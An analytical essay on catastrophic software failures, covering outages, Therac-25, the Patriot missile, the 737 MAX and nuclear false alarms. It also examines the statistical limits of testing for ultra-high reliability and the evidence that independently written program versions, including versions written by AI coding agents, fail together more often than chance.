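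Engineers restored the address record at 2:25 a.m., a little over two and a half hours after the trouble began. Most of the affected services were back to normal by 2:20 that afternoon, but AWS did not finish restoring some customers' databases until 4:05 the next morning. Much of the delay came from a loop like the one in the example. The system that manages AWS's physical servers holds a lease on each one, which it must keep renewing, and the renewals depend on DynamoDB. During the outage, leases expired across the region. When DynamoDB came back, the system tried to renew so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and says it had no established procedure for recovering from it. After trying other measures, engineers limited incoming work and restarted some of the machines, which emptied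 their queues, and all the leases were restored by 5:28 a.m.

The health checks that remove faulty machines from service caused a further problem. New machines were joining before their network settings reached them, so some healthy machines failed a check and were removed, then passed the next check and returned. This constant switching also overloaded the checking system. At 9:36 a.m., engineers turned off part of the automatic removal to bring the healthy machines back.

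### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The staffs of the two federal market regulators published the official account that September as *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

At 2:32 p.m. a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Using volume as a guide makes sense in calm conditions, because heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers.

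High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the early contracts and then tried to get rid of them, largely by selling to each other. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised the volume without bringing in new buyers, and the higher volume made the program sell faster. The program finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours.

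The E-Mini fell by more than 5 per cent in under five minutes. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in it for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to rise. The pause interrupted the loop and gave other buyers time to come in, though it added no money to the market. Trouble continued for a while in individual shares, where many traders had switched off their systems, and some shares sold for a penny.

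The exchange disputed the weight that regulators put on the one large seller, arguing that the seller's orders were a small part of the trading. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, which made the market look weaker than it was. He later pleaded guilty to related charges. The feedback between falling prices and fast selling is well documented, but how much each participant contributed is still disputed.

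### The outages of November 2026

Several large American organisations had serious outages within a week in November 2026. The first, on Thursday 12 November, took down Microsoft's Exchange Online email service for nearly a day and cut off 450 million users, according to *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026).

In a report dated 20 November, Microsoft (2026) blamed an email outage on a hidden defect in the version of Windows on the servers that direct its email traffic. Three conditions exposed the defect: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved onto the same servers, and North America was at its busiest. Microsoft considers that combination normal and expects its servers would have handled it without the defect. Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026)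 adds that capacity was down by 14 per cent, which by itself raises the load on the remaining servers by about 16 per cent. As servers stopped responding, the service automatically moved their traffic elsewhere, and more than 80 per cent of the affected group eventually failed.

The next afternoon the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, stopped all takeoffs nationwide. Radar and communications had become unstable at 17 of its 22 centres for high-altitude traffic. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the trouble began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time and that traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m. It was the longest nationwide stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights, but cautioned that the stop did not directly cause all of them. *L3Harris blames router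 'incompatibility' in US ground stop* (CNA, 2026) reports that the stop affected 1.5 million passengers.

The contractor L3Harris had been installing a new network device in El Dorado, Arkansas, as part of a long programme to replace copper wires with optical fibre. The network then received roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which destabilised its older equipment. The network stabilised after L3Harris blocked El Dorado and a second site in Amarillo, Texas.

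The parties agree about the flood of data but not about what caused it:

- L3Harris (2026) blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent switch from copper to fibre, and has asked a manufacturer for a software change.
- Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which made the new device, told Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, that the device did exactly what its configuration told it to do, and that the request for new software was not addressed to it.
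- Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, told senators on 2 December that L3Harris had configured the device wrongly and created a "loop of data", as the Associated Press' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* (2026) reports.
- Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, had told a House committee a day earlier that the cause was a bad installation on a faulty fibre line.

Bedford gave the most detailed account. Technicians tried to install the device in October and failed. On 13 November a technician had trouble again and forced the installation through, unaware that the main fibre line had a fault. This caused a cascade on the backup copper line, which flooded the network. Bedford also described a design flaw that nobody had noticed until "three different elements" combined at the same moment.

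If he is right, Leveson's questions are the useful ones. The technician acted on a false belief about the line, and someone should ask why nothing corrected it. Duffy's complaint that L3Harris did not monitor the network adequately also concerns missing information, and he conceded that the FAA had supervised the contractor less than it should have. Blaming only the technician would fix neither the monitoring nor the supervision.

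Burke reports that 68 similar installations had caused no problems. That record makes a defect affecting every installation unlikely, but it is weak evidence against a failure that requires a rare combination of conditions. If one installation in a hundred met those conditions, the chance of 68 successes in a row would still be about even.

The ground stop does not refute the Berkeley researchers' argument, even though air traffic control was one of their main examples. The FAA kept aircraft on the ground because it could not rely on its radar and radio links, and waiting on the ground is much safer than flying without them. As a result, passengers and airlines had to deal with cancelled flights.

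On Monday 16 November, customers had trouble using JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank. The bank blamed a software bug in one of its own hardware systems (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026, *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*). Other banks slowed down only in their dealings with Chase, so the failure spread less than the first headlines suggested. United Airlines lost several applications used by pilots for half an hour, Apple had outages after an internal update, and a classified network at the National Security Agency went down, though officials did not say why.

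So many failures in a few days led people to suspect a cyberattack. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that these were separate outages linked to maintenance and technical changes. He also said in an interview that companies were fixing far more security weaknesses than before because AI models now find so many. Arun Sundararajan, a professor at New York University, found this plausible and told ABC News that the ability to find weaknesses had improved much faster than the ability to fix them (*US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*, 2026). His colleague Vasant Dhar was unconvinced and said that "no one has fully explained anything" except that patches had caused outages.

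The details published since then support the part about maintenance better than the part about hurried security fixes. The work at El Dorado was a planned upgrade that had already failed once in October, and Bedford described such replacements as ordinary business. Microsoft's maintenance was also planned. A July fix introduced the defect there, so haste in July might explain it, but haste in November can't. JPMorgan's "software bug" is consistent with almost any explanation. We would also need to know how many outages of this size happen in an ordinary week to tell whether the cluster needs a shared cause.

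Duffy told the Senate that "this particular incident will not happen again". He may well be right, since on more than 60 other devices the FAA has turned off the function that started the flood. It is still unclear how many other combinations could start one, and Bedford said that the agency was searching the network for further design problems. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports that after the hearing, the Department of Transportation asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris's testing, installation and monitoring. L3Harris welcomed the investigation and denied Duffy's claim that it had withheld test logs.

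## How much harm have software failures done, and how much have they nearly done?

The failures described so far mostly wasted people's time and money. They are not severe enough to support the third premise of the argument from rare software failure, that some software controls things whose failure would be catastrophic. But investigators have also documented software failures that killed people and several computer errors that put nuclear forces on alert.

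### Failures that killed people

The Therac-25 was a radiation machine for treating cancer. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, installed eleven of them, and between June 1985 and January 1987 the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays, which it made by firing about a hundred times as much current at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each mode.

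*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes two fatal radiation overdoses at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in 1986. In March, an experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray, noticed her mistake and changed it to "e" for electron. The software needed about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets. If the operator finished an edit within that time, the turntable moved to its new position but the beam kept its old settings. The patient received a beam of X-ray strength with no target or filter in the way. The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below the one prescribed, so the operator pressed the key to continue, and the machine fired again. The patient died five months later. In April, the same sequence gave an overdose to a second patient, who died within three weeks. Engineers at AECL, the manufacturer, couldn't reproduce the fault until the clinic's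 physicist, Fritz Hager, told them how fast they had to type.

An older model, the Therac-20, contained the same bug. At the University of Chicago, the bug blew fuses whenever a new class of students arrived and made odd edits, but it hurt nobody because separate hardware circuits blocked the beam. AECL had left many such circuits out of the Therac-25 and relied on software. Leveson recounts in *Medical Devices* that AECL's safety analysis excluded programming errors and gave "computer selects wrong mode" a probability of four in a billion, with no justification.

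The US Army designed its Patriot missile system to shoot down Soviet aircraft in Europe and to move every few hours to avoid detection. In the 1991 Gulf War, batteries stayed in one place and ran for days. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, explains how running for so long made the system inaccurate. The system counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count to seconds to predict where a missile would appear next. One tenth has no exact binary form, so the 24-bit arithmetic lost about a ten-millionth of a second on every count. After 100 hours the error had reached 0.34 seconds, and the system was searching 687 metres from the right place.

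On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to fire at an incoming Scud missile after running for over 100 hours. The Scud hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. It also wounded 97 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. Two weeks earlier, Israeli data had shown a measurable drift after only eight hours, which implied that a battery would lose its target after about 20 hours. Army officials didn't calculate this because they assumed nobody ran a battery for that long. They wrote a correction and warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the computer, which took at most 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

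It's less clear that the bug caused 28 deaths. GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) summarises a professor's argument that Patriots destroyed no Scud warheads during the war. The Army claimed much better results. If the professor was right, a working battery might not have saved anyone.

The Boeing 737 MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one. On a Lion Air flight from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, that sensor's reading was about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the pilots lost control, and all 189 people on board died. A similar failure killed 157 people on an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019.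 The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) also counts a diver who died recovering bodies from the first crash.

Boeing had considered the possibility that MCAS might activate by mistake, and rated the hazard "major", two grades below "catastrophic". *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, says that Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator but did not simulate the faulty sensor. In the real flights, the bad sensor reading also made the captain's control column shake and produced conflicting speeds and altitudes, and the pilots did not react as Boeing had assumed.

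MCAS was dangerous because of a design decision, so checking the code for mistakes would probably not have revealed the danger. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, believes that nearly all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements rather than bad code, so the Therac-25's coding errors make it unusual. In all three cases people also made the outcome worse by ignoring warnings or leaving out a backup, so the tolls can't be attributed to software alone.

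The two crashes show that software can contribute to hundreds of deaths. That is a catastrophe, but a small one compared with one that kills millions.

### False alarms of nuclear attack

Most of the evidence that software failures could do greater harm comes from events that did almost no damage. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) and other American command posts showed a mass Soviet missile attack. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. The alarm ended because satellites and radars showed no launches.

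NORAD was testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulation got into the live display in a way nobody could later reproduce. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents, calls it a distortion to say that somebody loaded a training tape by mistake, which is the popular account.

The best-known part of the story is less certain. Robert Gates, later the defence secretary, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, got a call at 3 a.m. saying that 2,200 missiles were coming, and was a minute from ringing President Carter when another call cancelled the alarm. Gates placed this in November 1979, but Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, places it on 3 June 1980. Notes published in 2020 by the aide who supposedly made the first call raise doubts about whether it happened as described.

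*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), written for the Senate, investigates a false alarm early on 3 June 1980. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message to check that the lines worked. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A failing chip changed some of the zeros to twos. Strategic Air Command saw two missiles, then many more, and ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. Three days later, NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the problem, and another false alarm sent the crews back to their aircraft.

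The usual story is that a 46-cent chip nearly started a war. The chip was the trigger, but the design fault was a test message that one broken part could turn into an attack. NORAD couldn't even see what it was sending. Hart and Goldwater found that the command posts disbelieved the data within minutes, for three reasons:

- The sensors, which fed some of their data directly to each post, showed nothing.
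- The numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce.
- Different posts were seeing different numbers.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was in no way close to launching a nuclear war. GAO officials told Congress in 1985 that false warnings had brought forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both can be right, because a bomber taking off because of a false warning would be a premature reaction but still many steps from war. Scott Sagan thought the same errors might have ended worse during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test, according to the National Security Archive.

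The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 is harder to check. Three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, so relations with the United States were very bad. A new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later said that nobody would start a war with five missiles, and that he distrusted the system. Ground radars detected nothing, and investigators blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

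The common claim that Petrov saved the world is uncertain. He had no power to launch missiles, and his superiors might not have believed the warning or acted on it. The alarm and his report are well attested, but the details rest largely on interviews that he and a retired general gave years later, and no Soviet records as full as the American ones are public.

### One update, 8.5 million machines

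CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the core of Windows. On 19 July 2024 it sent its customers new rules for detecting attacks. According to the company's root cause analysis, rules of this type had 21 data fields, but the program supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted any value in the last field, so the program never had to read it. One of the new rules checked that field, so the program tried to read a value that wasn't there, and Windows crashed.

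CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed by then, under 1 per cent of those running Windows. Many crashed again each time they started, so staff had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The insurance firm Parametrix used a model to estimate that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly.

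The mismatch between 20 and 21 was an ordinary bug, but it did so much damage because millions of machines had the same software and received the update almost at once. Suppose a thousand hospitals each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of a computer failure on any day. If their systems are independent, about one hospital fails each day, and it can send patients to the others. If they all depend on one program that fails one day in a thousand, the average is still one hospital a day, but all thousand fail together about once every three years. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. CrowdStrike now releases such updates in stages, so a bad one should crash only a few machines before the company can stop it.

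### Why the worst failure so far is a poor guide

The tallest of 10,000 men is probably within a few centimetres of the tallest of another 10,000. Losses from computer failures don't behave like that. Their distribution appears to be *heavy-tailed*, which means that the chance of exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the size grows. A common example is the power law:

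$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{x_0}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $X$ is the size of a loss, $x_0$ is the smallest loss counted, and a smaller $\alpha$ means a heavier tail. *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2010) estimated $\alpha$ at about 0.7 for the number of people whose data each breach exposed. At that value, breaches ten times as large are about a fifth as common.

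If breaches keep coming at the same rate, the chance that the worst of the next ten years is at least $k$ times as large as the worst of the last ten is

$$\frac{1}{1 + k^{\alpha}}$$

For $k = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.7$, someone who prepared only for a repeat of the worst breach on record would have about a one-in-six chance of facing one ten times larger.

Financial losses are just as lopsided. Biener, Eling and Wirfs (2015), in *Insurability of Cyber Risk*, examined 994 reported losses from computer failures and attacks. The average was about $40 million, but the median was under $2 million, and a single case of about $13 billion made up a third of the total. A study done just before that case would have found a much lower average.

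Researchers disagree about the shape of the curve. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016) found in *Hype and Heavy Tails* that a log-normal distribution fitted the sizes of American data breaches over ten years. This distribution is also heavy-tailed, but it makes the largest events rarer than a power law does. A few dozen large events are too few to show which is right, and estimates of extreme losses depend on the choice.

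These studies measure losses in data records and dollars. A curve fitted to stolen passwords does not give the probability of a failure that kills a million people, because such a failure would need a different mechanism and because real losses always have an upper limit. But since the measured losses are heavy-tailed, we can't infer that a failure a hundred times worse than any so far is practically impossible.

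### Why has there been no global catastrophe?

Computers have helped run weapons, power stations and banks for more than half a century, and no software failure has caused a global catastrophe. A critic can fairly credit this to people who stepped in when machines went wrong, and to systems separate enough to contain the damage, rather than to luck. In June 1980, officers compared NORAD's numbers with sensor data that came by another route. The Therac-20's safety circuits did not depend on its software. Even CrowdStrike's update left over 99 per cent of Windows machines working.

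The usual reply is that both protections are getting weaker. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) argue in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* that automated systems increasingly interact with people and each other in real time, and that giving AI a broader role makes the whole system harder for its operators to understand. MCAS moved the aircraft's tail automatically, and did so again five seconds after the pilots corrected it. AI agents now do long tasks with little supervision. More organisations also depend on the same few suppliers, as the Amazon and CrowdStrike outages showed.

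The reply is a good argument against treating the past record as a guarantee, but it doesn't show that the total risk has risen. Engineers have also improved their safeguards, and a shared system can be easier to repair because one correction fixes it for everyone. Designers also don't always remove people from the most important decisions. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union had partly automated that decision with Perimeter, a system for launching a retaliatory strike if the country's leaders were dead, but a few officers in a bunker still had to act.

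Human intervention in 1980 was also less dependable than it sounds. On 3 June, a duty officer at the Pentagon called a higher-level conference even though every command post already thought the data was false. Hart and Goldwater say he called it to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But one of the conference's procedures put a command aircraft in the air over the Pacific after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack.

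### What near misses can show

We can learn very little from three nuclear alarms without a war about the chance that such an alarm leads to war. All three would pass peacefully one time in eight if each had a 50 per cent chance of leading to war, and almost certainly if each had a one in a million chance. We therefore can't tell from the number of alarms whether the world was lucky or the safeguards were excellent.

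The danger of a false alarm depends on what else would have had to go wrong for it to cause a disaster. Hart and Goldwater report that in the 18 months to June 1980, American commanders held 3,703 routine conferences about signals from the sensors or changes to them, 147 about possible threats to North America, and four at the next level up. Two of those four came from computer errors. The commanders never held the final kind of conference, which brings in the president. Several barriers therefore remained in June 1980, and some of them, such as the satellites and the radars, worked on different physical principles. That is evidence of safety, though a crisis could weaken several barriers at once by making everyone readier to believe a warning.

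Near misses can also make a safeguard less effective. The Therac-25 stopped so often for harmless reasons that the operator had learned to press the key and continue. At another clinic, a therapist reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days.

People can learn only from the near misses they hear about. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no record of false warnings that came from its own computers. AECL told the Tyler clinic that it knew of no other overdoses, though it had already dealt with at least one.

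The clearest near miss in these cases happened the day before the Lion Air crash, on the same aircraft with a different crew. MCAS began pushing the nose down because of the same faulty sensor. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem, and the crew used cutoff switches to turn off the electric motor that MCAS was using, then landed safely in Jakarta. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee found that the captain reported several of the warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention using the switches, and the next crew took off the following morning without knowing that the previous crew had used them.

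## Can testing, backups or proof show that a failure is rare enough?

Accident records and near misses help little with a new system, because its makers have to show that it is safe enough before anybody depends on it. They can run the program many times and count the failures, write several versions that check each other, or prove mathematically that the program does what it should. All three methods work up to a point, but testing cannot come close to confirming the strictest targets, such as less than one failure in a billion hours.

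### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a program has handled $n$ inputs without failing, and each input came independently from its operational profile. If the program fails on each input with probability $p$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. A large $p$ would make the run very surprising. To find the largest $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with it, set that chance to 5 per cent:

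$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking natural logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under what statisticians call the *rule of three*, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure probability after $n$ trials without a failure is about $3/n$. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) sets out the results for safety engineers. For example, a claim of less than one failure in 10,000 demands needs 30,000 demands without a failure at 95 per cent confidence and 46,000 at 99 per cent.

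The UK's flight-plan software had processed about 15 million plans over five years before one stopped it in August 2023. By the rule of three, that record could not rule out a failure probability as high as one in five million plans. At three million plans a year, that would mean a shutdown every 20 months. The true upper limit was higher, because older versions of the software had processed many of those plans.

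The rule gives an upper limit, and the real probability may be much lower or even zero. The 95 per cent describes the method rather than this particular program. If $p$ were above the bound, a run with no failures would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. Engineers who want a probability for $p$ itself need a Bayesian calculation, which updates a prior belief with the test results. If they start by treating every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, they end up 95 per cent sure that $p$ is below about $3/n$, the same bound as before.

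A more favourable prior gives a lower bound, so it is tempting to let the prior do the work. Littlewood and Strigini showed in 1993 how much work it would have to do. Consider a program that runs continuously and has run for $t_0$ hours without failing. For someone with no strong prior opinion about its failure rate, the chance that it survives another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 10,000 hours without failure, the software therefore has an even chance of lasting another 10,000. An engineer who wants to claim an even chance of a billion failure-free hours must have started with confidence equivalent to nearly a billion hours of failure-free testing. The 10,000 hours of actual testing add almost nothing to that confidence.

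### A million years of testing

Engineers use the term *ultra-high reliability* for failure rates below about one in ten million per hour, which regulators demand of systems that hold lives in their hands. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out at NASA what it would take to confirm such a rate. Their example is a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is

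$$\frac{10 \text{ hours}}{10^{-9}} = 10^{10} \text{ hours}$$

A tester with one copy would wait ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average to see one failure. Ten copies would cut the wait to 114,000 years, and 10,000 copies would cut it to 114 years. By the rule of three, supporting the claim with 95 per cent confidence would take three times as long in each case, with no failures during the test.

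Testing faster than real time helps if the system receives inputs rarely. If it receives one input a day and testers can check each in a tenth of a second, the wait shrinks to about 16 months. But a flight-control program receives ten or more inputs a second, and checking that an answer is right often takes longer than computing it.

Testers also fix the faults they find, so a program should improve during testing. *Reliability growth models* measure the improvement so far and extend the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which a program called A1 went through six recorded stages of repair. Its failure probability per input fell from 98 per cent to 0.08 per cent, and they fitted the curve

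$$\ln p_k = 0.2358 - 1.415k$$

where $k$ is the number of bugs removed. On this curve, each repair cuts the failure probability by about three-quarters. A system with ten inputs a second receives 360,000 during a ten-hour flight, so the target of one in a billion per flight means a failure probability of about $2.8 \times 10^{-15}$ per input. The curve reaches that after 23 repairs, which sounds manageable.

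However, testers have to see a bug cause a failure before they can fix it. Bug 23 would cause a failure about once in $10^{14}$ inputs, so finding it would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

The curve also assumes larger improvements than the last three repairs in the data achieved, which cut A1's failure probability by only about a third each. But a steeper or flatter curve would hardly change the wait, because the last bug that needs fixing always causes failures at a rate close to the target. Even if testers can predict the trend, they still need to see failures almost as rare as the ones the target allows.

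Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, found similar diminishing returns in a command and control system. Testers ran it almost 12 times as long, but the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Testers also can't tell from a growth model whether the latest repair introduced a new fault. Even for a modest target, the cautious course is therefore to treat the repaired program as new and count only the time it has run without failure since the last change.

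The 1992 edition of aviation's software guidelines concluded that no available method gave trustworthy results at the required level, so it set no numerical failure rate for software and instead prescribed ways of developing and checking it. Littlewood accepts that good practice is necessary but points out that nobody has shown it to be sufficient to keep failures down to one in a billion hours.

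### Smaller claims that testing can support

Many safety systems need much less than this. A reactor's shutdown software has to act only when something goes wrong, so engineers can simulate each demand separately. The original target for the software at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station was less than one failure in 10,000 demands. According to Littlewood, experts judged before the software went into service that the evidence supported only one in 1,000, partly because the tests were not a fair sample of real demands. A reassessment of the whole plant's safety found that one in 1,000 was enough. Researchers later ran a statistical test on the scale needed to check the original target.

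Such figures can be very useful when demands are rare. If a shutdown system has to act once a year and fails once in 10,000 demands, it fails about once in 10,000 years. It is harder to show that failure is rare enough in programs that have to be right all the time.

*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) gives another reason to measure software reliability where possible. Suppose a program and a mechanical device back each other up, while a third part can cause a failure by itself. The device fails one time in 100 and the third part one time in 100,000. Engineers who assume that the program practically never fails will spend their money on the third part. But if the evidence supports a failure rate of only one in 100 for the program, it and the device will fail together about one time in 10,000, assuming their failures are independent. That is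 ten times as often as the third part fails, so the engineers should improve the program and the device first. An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten would be enough to correct the mistake.

Testing on that scale also takes little time for small programs. Ashmore, who worked at the UK's defence research laboratory, ran 320 tests a second on each core of an ordinary computer. With 32 cores, the 4.6 million clean tests needed to claim a failure rate below one in a million at 99 per cent confidence would take less than eight minutes. A program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no settings has only about 134 million possible inputs, so the same computer could try them all within a day, making statistics unnecessary. Both kinds of test require an automatic way to tell whether each answer is right, which some programs lack. For software that has to work continuously, claiming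 less than one failure per million hours with the same confidence would take 4.6 million hours of failure-free testing.

### When the inputs change

All these calculations assume that future inputs come from the same operational profile as the tests. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the match must be exact, because one new kind of input can ruin the estimate. For example, some critical software has a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its normal job. Engineers enter this mode with a special combination of inputs. The supplier's records will usually omit it, since it isn't part of normal use. If that combination occasionally comes up in a customer's plant, the software will occasionally fail there, however many failure-free hours the supplier has logged.

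Differences in surroundings can matter as much as differences in inputs. In another of their examples, a developer assured assessors that its software did not depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

Ladkin and Littlewood doubt that anyone could apply the method to an operating system, even one that has run for 100 million hours without failure. They treat everything that happens between start-up and shutdown as a single input, and such a long sequence almost never repeats. The mathematics requires only that future sequences come from the same source with the same frequencies, not that they repeat the old ones. But even that would be very hard to show for an operating system in a new machine.

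Engineers can adjust test results for a change in the mix of familiar inputs. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines an image classifier that is right about 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A tester who uses mostly cats will measure 94 per cent accuracy, and one who uses mostly dogs will measure 86. Germany has about three dogs to every four cats, so either tester could reweight the results and predict an accuracy of 90.7 per cent there. Reweighting can't help with inputs that the old profile never contained, such as the speeds that led to the loss of Ariane 5.

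### Do separate programmers make separate mistakes?

Hardware engineers build very reliable systems from ordinary parts by using several at once. If three computers vote and the majority wins, one can break without harm. Running the same program on all three doesn't protect against a fault in the program, so in the 1970s Algirdas Avižienis and Liming Chen proposed *N-version programming*. Separate teams write several programs from the same specification, and the system follows the majority.

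The attraction is clear from the arithmetic in Butler and Finelli. Suppose each of three programs fails on one run in a million. The majority can fail only if at least two programs fail on the same run. If they fail independently, the probability is about

$$3p^2 = 3 \times (10^{-6})^2 = 3 \times 10^{-12}$$

Suppose three programs each run once a second and would fail together about once in 100 million hours if their failures were independent. Engineers could then show ultra-high reliability by testing each program to a modest standard and multiplying the failure probabilities. Without independence, the same three programs could fail together as often as once in 100 hours.

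Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs without discussing them with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After the programs had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran them on a million simulated cases and checked their answers against those of a reference program.

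Six programs never failed, and all but four were right in more than 99.9 per cent of cases. But Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that at least two programs failed together in 1,255 of the million cases, compared with about 127 expected if they had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some programmers made the same mistake in geometry. Their programs had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line, which they could do from the angle at one of the points. If they do, the angle is 180 degrees when that point lies between the other two, and zero when it lies at one end. Some programmers remembered only one of these possibilities. All the shared faults in the first analysis involved students from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them.

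Programs can fail together even if their writers have nothing in common, because some inputs are harder than others. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee worked this out in 1985. Let $\theta(x)$ be the proportion of all the programs that people might write that fail on input $x$. The chance that two randomly chosen programs both fail on the same random input is the average of $\theta^2$, which equals

$$(\text{average of }\theta)^2 + \text{variance of }\theta$$

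The first term is the figure we would get if programs failed independently. The second is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Suppose 99 per cent of inputs cause no failures and each of the rest makes a tenth of programs fail. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000 on average. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million, but they actually do so on one in 10,000.

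Avižienis and several former students objected that the students in the experiment had followed no proper development method, that 200 tests were too few, and that the problem was too small to allow much variety. Their own project at UCLA had also produced a competing result, with only one identical pair among 82 faults removed from six programs before acceptance.

Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), answered that different faults can make programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults does not test independence. The UCLA project had not published the statistics needed to test it. Its specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. A NASA study of 20 programs, developed by a method much like UCLA's, tested independence and also rejected it. The reply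 is a good answer to the claim that better methods had restored independence, since nobody had shown that they did. But it doesn't show that a result from student programs of a few hundred lines applies to an aircraft's control system, and Knight and Leveson had said from the start that their result might not apply to other programs.

Voting did reduce failures in their experiment, and they had not claimed it was useless. The average failure rate was 0.0007 for single programs and 0.00004 for groups of three, about 18 times lower. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for groups would have been several hundred times lower.

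### AI programmers

Writing several versions of a program used to multiply its cost. AI models have made extra versions cheap, so researchers are studying the method again. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems that write software. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entrance test. Over a million cases, at least two programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Voting in groups of three still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and about two-thirds of the possible groups never failed.

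The choice of programming language made little difference. Shape of Code counted between 424 and 426 cases in each of the three languages that made two or more programs fail. If there were only 429 such cases in all, at least 416 of them must have done so in every language.

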